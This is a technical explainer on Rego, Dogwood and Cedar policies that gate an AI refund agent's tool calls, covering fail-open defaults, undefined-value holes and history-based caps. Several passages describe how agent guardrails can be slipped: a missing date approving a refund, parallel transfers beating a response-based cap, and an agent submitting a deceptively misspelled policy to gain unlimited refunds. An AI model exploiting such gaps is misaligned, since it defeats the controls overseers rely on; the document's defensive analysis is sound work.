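Cedar's checks cover every possible request because Cedar strictly limits what a policy can do. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), is far less restrictive and lets a policy go through a list, add up prices or fetch a record over the network during a decision. These features allow refund rules that Cedar can't express, but they make it much harder to prove anything about a policy.

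OPA is a general-purpose policy engine that reads requests as JSON, the format tool calls also use. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that Rego extends Datalog, a language for querying data with logical rules, to nested JSON documents. OPA has no built-in concept of a principal, action or resource. The enforcement point puts whatever facts it has into a document called `input`, and OPA can hold other facts, such as a list of supervisors, in a document called `data`.

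### The refund policy in Rego

The refund agent's two Cedar policies fit into one Rego file:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "ProcessRefund"
    input.args.amount < 500
    not expired
}

expired if {
    placed := time.parse_ns("2006-01-02", input.args.orderDate)
    time.add_date(placed, 0, 0, 90) < time.now_ns()
}
```

The pattern `"2006-01-02"` stands for year, month and day. Rego joins the lines inside a rule with "and", and it joins rules that share a name with "or". A second `allow` rule would therefore widen the policy, as a second permit policy does in Cedar.

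Rego has no built-in equivalent of `forbid`. Here the 90-day limit works only because the `allow` rule includes `not expired`. If someone adds an `allow` rule for gold-tier customers and leaves that line out, those customers can get refunds on orders of any age.

On 7 October 2026, the policy gives these results:

| Request | `amount < 500` | `expired` | `allow` |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450, ordered 1 September | true | undefined | true |
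| $620, ordered 1 September | false | undefined | false, by default |
| $450, ordered 2 June | true | true | false, by default |

A rule whose conditions don't all hold is undefined, which means it has no value. The expression `not expired` is true when `expired` is false or undefined. Most other expressions that contain an undefined value are also undefined, including `expired != true`. Replacing `not expired` with `expired != true` would therefore block every refund.

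### When a missing date allows a refund

Suppose the model requests $450 for the order from June but leaves out the order date. Without the date, `expired` is undefined, so `not expired` is true and the refund goes through. The line `default allow := false` doesn't block the refund, because the default applies only when no `allow` rule succeeds, and one succeeded here.

The same happens if the model writes "2 June 2026", which doesn't match the pattern. By default, a built-in function that fails returns undefined, and evaluation continues. Cedar has a similar weakness because it skips a forbid policy that causes an error, but its engine reports the error. Rego treats a missing field as an ordinary undefined value, so it reports no error.

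OPA has a strict setting that stops evaluation when a function call fails. It would catch the unreadable date but not the missing one, because an undefined argument doesn't make a function call fail. The setting is also unavailable for policies compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format for running code inside other programs.

A better repair is to treat every order as expired unless the policy can show otherwise:

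```
default expired := true

expired := false if {
    placed := time.parse_ns("2006-01-02", input.args.orderDate)
    time.add_date(placed, 0, 0, 90) >= time.now_ns()
}
```

The value of the default matters. `default expired := false` looks just as careful, but it would leave the hole open.

OPA has its own test command, and the keyword `with` lets a test substitute any input, stored data or built-in function:

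```
package refunds_test

import data.refunds

test_missing_date_denied if {
    not refunds.allow with input as {
        "tool": "ProcessRefund",
        "args": {"order": "A-1047", "amount": 450}
    }
}

test_recent_order_allowed if {
    refunds.allow with input as {
        "tool": "ProcessRefund",
        "args": {"order": "A-1047", "amount": 450, "orderDate": "2026-09-01"}
    } with time.now_ns as 1791331200000000000
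}
```

The first test fails on the original policy and passes on the repaired one. The second sets the clock to 7 October 2026, so its result doesn't depend on when someone runs it. It would also fail on a repair that denies everything.

### Lists, totals and outside data

Cedar can't require every item in a refund to cost less than $100. Rego can do it in one line:

```
every item in input.args.items { item.price < 100 }
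```

This condition is also true for an empty list, so the author may need a separate test that the list contains something.

A comprehension builds a new collection from an existing one. The following line adds up the prices:

```
total := sum([item.price | some item in input.args.items])
```

If the order contains two $300 coffee machines, the total is $600. With curly brackets instead of square ones, the comprehension builds a set, which drops duplicates, so the total falls to $300. A comprehension is never undefined, so if the call has no `items` field, the list is empty and the total is zero, which satisfies any upper limit.

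Rego's built-in functions can also read the clock and send web requests. A policy could use `http.send` to fetch the order date from the retailer's records instead of relying on the date the model wrote. But then the decision depends on another service, and the same request may get a different answer a minute later. If the lookup fails, the result may be undefined, and the policy writer has to make sure that an undefined result leads to a denial.

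### When the engine returns no decision

If a policy has no `default`, OPA may answer a query with an empty object instead of true or false. A program that blocks a call only when it receives `false` would then let the refund through. In *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say the safe behaviour is for the calling program to allow an action only if the result is true, and to deny it if the result is false or missing or if the engine can't be reached.

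Real products don't always follow this rule. *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, from the documentation of AI SDK, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications, describes a package that has OPA check each tool call. A policy can allow the call, deny it or send it to a person for approval. The package denies the call if the OPA engine fails but allows it if no rule matches, so a developer who writes rules only for refunds leaves every other tool open. For tools that an agent discovers through MCP, the package offers a wrapper that asks for human approval when no rule matches.

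Affinidi, a company that makes a gateway for agents, lets its customers attach a Rego policy to each MCP tool. Affinidi's *OPA policies* documents what happens when a tool has no working policy:

| Situation | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|
| No policy for this tool, but a default tool policy exists | The default policy decides |
| No policy for this tool and no default, but other tools have policies | Denied |
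| No tool policies and no default | Allowed |
| Every policy for this tool is switched off | Allowed |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. If the retailer switches off its refund policy for an hour to edit it, refunds of any size can meanwhile pass this check, though one of the gateway's broader policies may still block them. By contrast, Affinidi's appliance-wide policies apply to all of a customer's gateways or all of its agent endpoints, and if someone switches off or deletes one while it is still assigned, every gateway or endpoint it covers denies the affected traffic.

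Using the wrong field name can also lead to wrong decisions. Affinidi's *OPA policies reference* says that a gateway policy finds the user's login claims under `input.source_auth.claims`, while a tool policy finds them under `input.jwt`. It warns that a rule with the wrong name "silently denies the request", which is true of an ordinary condition but not of one negated with `not`. In a tool policy, `not input.source_auth.claims.suspended` is always true because that field is missing there, so the condition never stops a suspended customer.

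### What OPA's own tools can check

Several tools can find mistakes in a Rego policy before it goes into use, but each covers only part of the problem:

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Invalid syntax, unsafe uses of `not`, some conflicting rules | Conflicts that depend on the request |
| Schema annotations | Fields used with the wrong type | Requests that leave a field out |
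| Regal, a linter for Rego | Known bad patterns in the policy's text | Rules that are well written but wrong |
| `opa test` | Wrong decisions on the chosen examples | Every other request |
| Trial on real traffic | Denials that would disrupt legitimate work | Requests that nobody made during the trial |

OPA can skip type checks that depend on schema annotations without any warning. An annotation can give the expected types directly above a rule or refer to a separate schema file. OPA always uses the types written above the rule when it checks the policy, but it ignores the separate file if, for example, a build script omits the `--schema` option.

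*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) combines several of these methods to grade policies written by a language model. A policy counts as correct only if it compiles, passes Regal, allows the requests it should allow and denies those it should deny. This is a sensible standard for any Rego policy, but the refund policy with the missing-date flaw could meet it if no test included a call without a date.

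OPA also supports partial evaluation, the method AgentCore uses with Cedar to decide which tools to hide. If the analyst marks the refund's amount and date as unknown, OPA simplifies the policy and returns the conditions that remain. Like Cedar's validator, partial evaluation doesn't find contradictions between conditions, which takes a solver.

### What a solver could prove

A solver could handle the refund policy quite easily. Let A mean that the call contains an amount a, which we assume is a number. Let D mean that it contains a readable date d, and let n be the current time, with d and n counted in days. The original policy allows a refund exactly when this formula is true:

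```
A  ∧  a < 500  ∧  ¬(D ∧ d + 90 < n)
```

To look for refunds without a usable date, the analyst adds ¬D. One solution is a refund of $450 with no date, which is the flaw described above. In the repaired policy, the last part becomes D ∧ d + 90 ≥ n. This contradicts ¬D, so the solver finds no solution.

The same approach would work for policies that only compare individual fields. It becomes harder once a policy uses `every`, `some` or a comprehension, because the list it goes through can have any length. The analyst has to either set a maximum length, which may hide violations in longer lists, or use quantifiers, which may leave the solver without an answer. If a policy calls `http.send`, the analyst has to assume that the other service could send any reply, so the solver may report violations that never occur. Reading the clock causes little difficulty, since the time is another unknown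 number.

Snyk, a security company, writes that Rego is decidable, partly because OPA prevents some forms of recursion. Liu and colleagues write that comparing two Rego policies is undecidable in general. Both can be true, because Snyk's statement makes sense as a claim about evaluating one request, while comparing policies involves all possible requests.

Liu and colleagues give no proof. They mention recursive rules as a feature of Rego, but their conclusion doesn't depend on recursion. By combining `some` and `not` over data of any size, a policy can express any formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a formula is true for some finite set of data. So no tool can determine, for every Rego policy, whether it ever allows a request or whether it allows everything another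 policy does. A tool could still give reliable answers for a restricted part of the language.

According to Cutler and colleagues, no non-trivial policy language before Cedar had an encoding that was decidable, sound and complete. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* points out that OPA users also have to trust the engine itself. There is more than one engine to trust, because Affinidi's gateway runs Regorus, a separate Rust implementation.

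### Agents that propose their own policy

The document by Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. This version expires on 11 December 2026. The draft extends OAuth, a protocol that gives one application limited access to another on a user's behalf.

The authors argue that nobody can list in advance every step an agent will take when it shops for a laptop. They therefore propose that the agent write a Rego policy describing the limits it will work within. Suppose a customer's shopping assistant wants to claim refunds from the retailer:

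1. The assistant asks an authorization server for access. It sends a Rego policy and a plain list of the actions it wants, such as ProcessRefund.
2. The server checks the policy's syntax, looks for dangerous functions such as `http.send`, and compares the list of actions with what the assistant may do. It may also ask the customer for consent.
3. The server issues a signed token that contains the policy or a reference to it.
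4. Each time the assistant requests a refund, the retailer's service evaluates the policy and allows or refuses the request.

This lets an agent carry its limits from one company to another, which a policy engine inside one company can't do. The weak point is the second step, where the server approves a policy without fully analyzing it. The assistant could submit a policy with these rules:

```
allow if {
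    input.action == "ProcessRefund"
    not too_large
}

too_large if input.ammount >= 500
```

Because `ammount` is misspelled, `too_large` is always undefined and the policy allows refunds of any size, though a person reading it quickly would see a $500 limit. The policy would probably pass every check in the second step, because its syntax is valid and its only action is one the assistant declared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could use negation in this way, and they make the service that receives the request responsible for the final check. The retailer should therefore keep its own refund limit and use the assistant's policy only to restrict refunds further.

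The draft also lets an agent exchange its token for one with a new policy. The server is supposed to verify that the new policy doesn't grant more than the old one, but because it can't do this for Rego in general, it may compare the lists of actions instead. The draft allows other policy languages, and Cedar's solver could compare the policies themselves. But the companies would first have to agree on a shared schema, whereas the draft lets each pair of companies choose the input format.

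### Comparisons of speed and security

Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared Cedar and Rego on three example applications and found Cedar 42.8 to 80.8 times faster. They did this work at Amazon, and such results depend on which applications the testers choose and how well they write each version. The difference matters little for most agents, because a model often takes a second or more to generate a tool call, and either engine should need only a tiny fraction of that time for a small policy.

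Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* presents 27 security tests, which Teleport funded and the security firm Doyensec built. Rego passed 7 tests and failed 18, while Cedar passed 17 and failed 4. The remaining tests didn't apply. Rego's failures included one that involved negating an undefined value, as in the missing-date example, and Cedar's included a deny rule that stops working when an error occurs.

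These totals are a poor basis for ranking the languages, and the testers discourage using the results to compare them. The testers predicted some results instead of running the tests, including 7 of Rego's and 9 of Cedar's. Several tests penalize Rego for having functions that reach the network or the host computer, which Cedar leaves out. Rego also failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed the same test with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests the timing was unreliable. The work is also not fully independent, because Teleport has its own engine in the test and the tests build on a 2024 review that AWS commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits.

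### When Rego is the better choice

Rego's strongest advantage is its range. Egan, in *OPA vs Cedar (Amazon Verified Permissions)*, notes that OPA handles many kinds of policy besides authorization, and that companies also have to package, distribute and audit their policies, which no language does by itself. Egan writes for Styra, the company that created OPA, so he has an interest in the comparison. But *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a system that translates prose rules into policies, also uses Rego, partly because people already use it with Kubernetes, Terraform and other common systems. A retailer's staff who already maintain Rego policies for its servers may make fewer mistakes in Rego than in a language they have just learned.

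Rego can also return more than a yes or no. With AI SDK, the retailer's policy could return "requires approval" for the $620 refund, with a reason for the supervisor. But OPA reports an error if two rules give the same decision different values. If one rule approves gold-tier refunds automatically and another sends refunds of $500 or more to a supervisor, a $620 refund for a gold-tier customer matches both, and AI SDK would deny it because of the error. The policy author can avoid this with `else`, which makes OPA use the first rule that matches, but the order of the rules then affects the decision.

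A retailer that needs lists or outside data for some rules can still keep its refund limit simple. If the application supplies the order date and total price, as it would with Cedar, the refund limit only compares a few values and is easy to translate for a solver.

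## What changes when a rule depends on what the agent did earlier?

The order date and total price in a refund rule describe the current request. Other rules depend on what the agent did minutes or hours before:

- A refund of $500 or more needs a supervisor's approval first.
- The agent may send at most $5,000 in bank transfers per session.
- Once the agent has read customer records, it may not email anyone outside the company.

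Cedar can't decide from the request alone whether a rule that depends on earlier events is met, because the same $620 refund should fail before the approval and succeed after it. The application could pass in the missing facts, as with `refundedToday`, but each new rule would need more code to track them.

In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier tool calls. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore supports Dogwood, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood also keeps Cedar's decision rule.

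### Conditions on earlier events

Dogwood adds a clause, `when temporal`, for temporal conditions, which are conditions on earlier events in a session as well as on the current request. The following policy permits larger refunds after an approval. It follows an AWS example about selling shares, with the gateway's long names shortened:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
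when { context.input.amount < 2000 }
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Here ApproveRefund is a tool that shows the request to a supervisor and returns the supervisor's answer. The temporal condition holds if ApproveRefund returned an approval for the same amount on the same order within the last hour. The model writes the tool's inputs but not its output, so it can't approve its own refund. The retailer also needs a policy that permits calls to ApproveRefund, since a denied call never produces a response.

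AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | What a policy can read |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engine authorizes a call | The tool's inputs |
| Response | The tool returns successfully | Inputs and outputs |
| Error | The engine denies the call, or the tool fails | Inputs |

If the refund tool can't look up the order date itself, a policy can use response events to catch false dates. A temporal condition can require that a lookup tool returned the same order number and date earlier in the session, so a date the model made up would fail.

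A policy can use error events to stop a model from responding to a denied $620 refund by asking for $499. A forbid policy can block further refunds on an order for an hour after an error. But it would also block a legitimate retry after the payment service fails, and each blocked attempt adds a new error that restarts the hour.

The email rule combines an ordinary condition with a temporal one:

```
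forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when { !(context.input.to like "*@retailer.example") }
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"ReadCustomerRecord"::request{
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

The policy matches requests rather than responses because AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, and a fast agent might send its email before then. The rule is crude because it treats customers like anyone else outside the company, so an agent that has read a customer's record can't email her a confirmation.

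### The logic behind the operators

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists four operators for common rules:

| Operator | What it finds | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event happened within a time window | Approval before a refund |
| `count_within` | How many times it happened | At most three transfers in five minutes |
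| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | At most ten customers' records in an hour |
| `sum_within` | A running total | At most $5,000 in transfers |

These are shorthand for formulas in part of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means the logic can relate events at different times, and "metric" means it can measure the time between them. "First-order" means it can use variables for data, such as an order number that must be the same in two events.

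A history is a sequence of events, where event i has the time τᵢ. The logic defines whether a formula holds at each event. In the standard definitions, adapted to Dogwood's names, w is the length of the window, φ and ψ are conditions, and ⊨ means "satisfies":

```
i ⊨ formerly within w φ   ⇔  ∃ j ≤ i. τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w  ∧  j ⊨ φ

i ⊨ φ since within w ψ    ⇔  ∃ j ≤ i. τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w  ∧  j ⊨ ψ
                              ∧  (∀ k. j < k ≤ i → k ⊨ φ)
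```

The second operator, `since`, requires that ψ held at some event in the window and that φ has held at every event after it. AWS uses it for single-use approvals, where ψ is "a supervisor approved" and φ is "no transfer completed".

Both operators refer only to past events, because the engine has to allow or refuse a call before it runs. A policy engine can refuse a call but can't force the agent to make one, so it can't ensure that every complaint eventually gets a reply. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen.

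### A $5,000 cap, event by event

Suppose the retailer refunds business customers by bank transfer, using a tool named TransferFunds. One ordinary policy permits transfers of more than $0. A second policy, modelled on AWS's example of a cumulative budget, sets the cap:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"TransferFunds", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (used: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (position: Timepoint).
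       where (formerly within 24h (
         Action::"TransferFunds"::request{
           eventResource: resource, input.amount: dollars }
         && tp(position)))) == used
    && used > 5000
};
```

The variable `dollars` stands for the amount of each transfer, and `position` for its place in the history. In this type of logic, a sum counts each distinct solution once, so without `position` two transfers of $2,000 would count as one. The sum includes the current request.

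In this session, the bank rejects one of the transfers:

| Time | Event | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Request for $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow |
| 10:01 | Response: $2,000 paid | | |
| 10:20 | Request for $2,500 | $4,500 | Allow |
| 10:21 | Error: the bank rejects the transfer | | |
| 10:30 | Request for $1,000 | $5,500 | Deny |
| 10:31 | Request for $500 | $5,000 | Allow |

The denied $1,000 doesn't count towards the last sum, because AgentCore records it as an error, not as an authorized request. The $2,500 that the bank rejected does count, so the cap is used up even though the customers have received only $2,500.

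The permit policy also needs its minimum of $0. Without it, the agent could request a transfer of −$5,000, which would lower the sum and let the agent transfer another $5,000.

### Three transfers at once

Summing responses instead of requests would avoid counting failed transfers, but it opens a serious hole. Agents often make several tool calls in parallel. InfoQ describes AWS's example, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them settles:

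| Event | Sum over responses | Decision | Sum over requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second request | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third request | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |
| Total paid | $6,000 | | $4,000 | |

The two policies differ by one word. Adding the current request's amount to the sum over responses wouldn't help, because each transfer would then count as $2,000, still well under the cap.

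Summing requests works only if the engine records one decision before it makes the next. Otherwise, it could check two requests at once and leave each out of the other's total. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, which should prevent this. The transfers can still run in parallel.

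The one-time approval has a similar weakness, because under AWS's policy a transfer uses up the approval only when it completes. If the agent requests two transfers immediately after one approval, neither has completed when the engine checks the second, so the definition of `since` allows both. If the policy matched transfer requests instead of completed transfers, each transfer would block itself, because the history includes the current request. A safer rule would count transfer requests and approvals and deny a transfer when the requests outnumber the approvals. The payment service could also number each approval and accept it only once.

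### Keeping a history that policies can rely on

Cedar needs only the current request and the entity store, while Dogwood also needs a reliable record of past events. According to InfoQ, AWS expects anyone who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore to provide trustworthy timestamps, authenticate events, and keep tool and field names consistent, because a renamed tool would no longer match its earlier events. Operators must also store the history durably, ensure that one customer company's events never reach another's policies, and set a schedule for deleting the history, since tool calls contain personal data. AWS intends the open-source interpreter for trying out the language, not for production.

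Evaluation can slow down as the history grows. If a rule requires any approval in the last hour, the engine can store just the time of the latest one, but if the rule matches order numbers and amounts, the engine has to keep every approval. AgentCore limits the slowdown by allowing at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of 24 hours.

The retailer also has to decide when a session begins and ends. The program that calls the gateway sends a session ID with each request, and AgentCore combines it with the user's identity, so two users can't share a history. But a user can reset every count and total by starting a new session. The documentation warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a caller who chooses the session ID, although the launch post claims that agents can't bypass temporal policies, whatever bugs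 their code contains. The retailer should therefore have its web server set the ID, where the agent can't change it.

Changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, and new sessions start with no history. A hard limit on how much a customer can receive in a day is safer if it relies on the refund service's own records instead of a session's history.

A history contains only events that pass through an enforcement point. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one Dogwood history. A rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a customer-data folder, whether a shell command or a Python script read it. But if the developer grants the agent direct access to that folder in the configuration file, the reads never enter the history and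 the rule has no effect.

### One history or every history?

To decide a request, the engine checks a formula against one recorded history. This is a finite task because the engine only has to check the events and values in that record. Proving that a policy works for every possible history is much harder. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

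For rules that mention only the order of tools, such as "a lookup must come before a refund", the general problem is decidable, though it can be slow. Decidability is no longer guaranteed when rules also refer to data. Metric first-order temporal logic contains ordinary first-order logic, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which also rules out a general comparison of Rego policies, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in the full logic, whether some finite history satisfies it. The narrower set of conditions that AgentCore accepts may still be decidable.

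It also does not prevent proofs about particular policies. For example, there is a short proof that the $5,000 cap holds over any 24-hour period. The engine authorized the last transfer in the period only because the transfers authorized in the 24 hours up to that moment, including this one, totaled at most $5,000. That total includes every transfer authorized in the period, and no amount is negative, so the transfers in the period also total at most $5,000. The proof covers every history of a single session, provided that the engine records requests correctly. The three parallel transfers are a counterexample for the cap that sums responses.

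Temporal policies need such checks, as AWS's launch post inadvertently shows. It presents policies for a banking agent that trades shares, and at least three things are wrong with them:

- The $60,000 cap on trades adds up the costs in price lookups instead of trades.
- The policy meant to stop trading when the human adviser has been away for 15 minutes does the reverse, and permits trades only when the adviser has been away.
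- Most of the requirements for a trade are separate permit policies, so a trade that meets any one of them goes through.

### What Cedar's solver could still prove

According to InfoQ, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each temporal condition before Cedar makes its decision, and puts the result into a field of the request's context. Cedar then reads this field like any other attribute. This suggests a way to recover part of the analysis by treating the field as an unknown that could be true or false. The suggestion is an inference from Dogwood's design, not a description of an existing tool.

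Let h be the field for "a supervisor approved this refund within the last hour". Together with the $500 limit and the 90-day window, the approval policy allows a refund when this formula is true:

```
(a < 500  ∨  (a < 2000  ∧  h))  ∧  ¬(d + 90 < n)
```

To check whether a refund of $500 or more can go through without approval, the analyst adds the constraints a ≥ 500 and ¬h. These rule out both ways of satisfying the first part, so the solver finds no solution. The result holds for every history because h is either true or false in each.

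The same method would catch the third mistake in the banking example. A policy for trades under $25,000 has no condition on market prices, so the solver could return a $15,000 trade for which the field "the agent checked the price recently" is false. The policy's author would see that the price-check requirement should have been a forbid policy.

The method can't check how a field's value is computed. The cap that sums requests and the cap that sums responses each become a single true-or-false field, so the solver can't tell them apart. It could prove that the policies deny a transfer when the field is true, but not that the field is true whenever the total exceeds $5,000. For the same reason, it would miss the banking agent's faulty sum.

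The solver can also raise false alarms. If one field means "an approval in the last hour" and another means "an approval in the last day", the solver may set the first to true and the second to false, which is impossible in any real history. The analyst can rule this out by adding the assumption that the first implies the second. With many fields, someone has to find and justify all such assumptions, and a wrong one could hide a real violation.

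AWS may be working towards a fuller analysis. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the December 2026 preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies, looks for conflicts between them and deploys the approved ones to AgentCore or Strands Box. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* adds that Greenlight searches combinations of possible tool calls and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. Greenlight's proofs hold only for the rules and the system as the company has modelled them, and it is unclear whether they cover Dogwood's temporal conditions.

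### Other ways to write rules about history

Researchers have proposed several history-aware systems for agents since late 2025. They differ mainly in how people write the rules and what the history contains:

| System | How people write rules | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Conditions added to permit and forbid policies | Each call against the session's events |
| Agent-C | Temporal constraints | Each call against earlier inputs, outputs and tool state |
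| Sapien | Patterns of allowed sequences | Whether the calls so far fit the start of an allowed sequence |
| MonPoly | Formulas in metric first-order temporal logic | Recorded runs, in the study described below |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls while the model is generating them. In one example, the model tries to use a tool before the user has logged in. Agent-C detects the violation and gives the model feedback so it can produce a permitted call instead. Agent-C's history includes both the tools' state and their outputs. For the refund agent, a rule could therefore use the order's actual status, which may have changed since the agent last looked it up.

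*Sapien* (2026) uses policies that specify which sequences of tool calls an agent may make. They resemble regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, but with tool calls in place of letters. A policy could allow "look up an order, then refund the same order". After looking up A-1047, the agent could refund that order but not A-1052. This extends default deny to whole sequences, so it blocks harmful combinations that nobody thought to forbid, but it also blocks useful steps that nobody expected. To reduce this problem, Sapien provides an operator for steps that may interleave and allows gaps in a policy, which it fills with generated policies during the run. It can also have a language model judge conditions written in plain English, but those parts of a policy are less predictable than ordinary rules.

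*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same family of logic as Dogwood. It applies MonPoly, an existing program for checking such formulas, to recorded agent runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The paper treats a reliable record of where data came from (provenance) as a prerequisite for enforcing rules about history. The retailer's email rule also needs provenance because it identifies confidential data by the name of the tool that read it. If another tool returns the same customer record in a search result, the rule doesn't apply.

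## Can rules written in prose be translated into policies that mean the same?

Refund rules usually start as sentences in a company handbook, and someone has to turn them into policies before an engine can enforce them. Suppose the retailer's handbook contains the sentence "refunds over $500 need a manager". Here are two Cedar versions of it, each meant to sit beside a policy that permits all refunds:

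```
// Version 1: a manager has to request the refund
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { principal in Team::"managers" };

// Version 2: a manager has to have approved the refund
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { resource.managerApproved };
```

Both are valid if the schema gives every order a true-or-false attribute named `managerApproved`. They disagree about a $620 refund in two cases:

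| Who requests the refund? | Has a manager approved it? | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes | Deny | Allow |
| A manager | No | Allow | Deny |

A solver can find both cases and report that the two versions are incomparable. It can't determine which version the handbook's author meant, because it has only the formulas for the two policies. But the retailer can use the counterexamples to ask the author whether the agent may issue a $620 refund at the customer's request if a manager has approved it.

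The sentence is also unclear about whether everyone can have a refund of $500 or less, and whether two $300 refunds on one order count as $600. "Manager" could mean any manager or only the one responsible for the order. An employee might know the answers or ask a colleague. A language model may guess, and the resulting policy will look as complete as one written by someone who knew the answers.

### Drafting, checking and revising

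Most translation systems have a language model draft the policy and use formal tools to check it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a typical version from Sondera, the company where all three work:

1. A program generates a Cedar schema from the agent's MCP tool descriptions.
2. A language model receives the schema, the tool descriptions, the agent's system prompt and the company's policy documents, and drafts a set of policies.
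3. Cedar's tools check the draft for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, policies that never apply and policies that conflict. Errors go back to the model, which gets up to three retries.
4. A second language model judges whether the draft matches the original text, and its criticism also goes back to the first.

Step 3 would accept both versions of the manager rule. Step 4 does address meaning, but the second model may make the same guess as the first.

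*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sondera's system and AgentCore's drafting service check drafts for general faults, such as policies that never apply. Neither compares the draft with an approved statement of each requirement.

### Agreeing on a target first

AutoCedar, a system from the Stevens Institute of Technology, prepares such a statement before it writes the policy. The statement consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow, as in the retailer's `ceiling.cedar`. For every floor F and ceiling C that apply to a tool, the finished policy P has to satisfy:

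```
F  ⊆  allowed(P)  ⊆  C
```

A policy that denies every refund would pass a check with only a ceiling, and one that allows every refund would pass a check with only a floor. The document leaves open the requests between the two, so the policy can allow or deny them.

To build the target, the system splits the document into sentences. A language model then proposes which tool calls each sentence restricts and how the sentences combine. In a music app example, band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". The quoted rule could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could require the band member to also be the producer. The word "also" suggests the first reading, and the system records that choice explicitly.

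For each sentence, the model also writes a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, sees the condition in plain English beside the original sentence and approves or rejects it. If it's unclear from the document whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts the reviewer for an answer. An ordinary program then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces.

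The model writes the policy only at this point. If the policy exceeds a ceiling, the system sends the model a counterexample and an instruction to tighten the conditions. If the policy misses part of a floor, the instruction is to loosen them. The ceilings and floors stay fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening them. If the model hasn't succeeded after 20 attempts, the system returns no policy.

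In one run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first draft of the policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. The second draft passed all 79 checks.

This feedback works well when the target is known. Vatsa and colleagues built CedarBench, which has 221 tasks, each with a schema and a target. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both met the target on every task, in fewer than three attempts on average. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 met 84 targets in a single attempt when shown the target. It met 94 with the verifier's ordinary error messages and all 100 with the more specific instructions.

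A related study from the same group supports this. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested a small open model they had trained to write Cedar. It got 42.9% of policies right on the first attempt. One retry raised this to 64.0% when the model received the failed checks and counterexamples, but to only 45.3% when the feedback was just that the policy had failed.

### How often is the meaning right?

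A policy that meets its target is still wrong if the target misstates the requirement. To test whether translating prose rules into policies preserves their meaning, Vatsa and colleagues needed policies whose meaning they already knew. They outlined 43 application domains by hand, expanded the outlines with a language model's help and reviewed the result. From these they assembled 200 precise specifications, and a program compiled each one into a reference policy. A language model then rewrote each specification as prose. A translation of that prose into a policy counted as correct if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy.

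| | AutoCedar | The same model writing the policy directly |
|---|---|---|
| Finished policies | 197 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Equivalent to the reference | 178 (89.0%) | 132 (66.0%) |

Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and received the correct schema. All 197 of AutoCedar's finished policies met their own targets, but 19 were wrong because a solver had verified them against targets that did not match the prose. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied.

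Real handbooks are probably harder, because this prose came from complete specifications. The group also used requirements documents for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. They derived 316 test requests from another research team's annotations of these documents. Here each method had to write its own schema:

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
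| Requests its schema could express | 270 of 316 | 253 of 316 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 | 109 |

AutoCedar's decisions were almost always right when its schema could express the request, but the schema couldn't express one request in seven. These tests cover only selected requests, so a policy could pass them all and still differ from the requirements on other requests.

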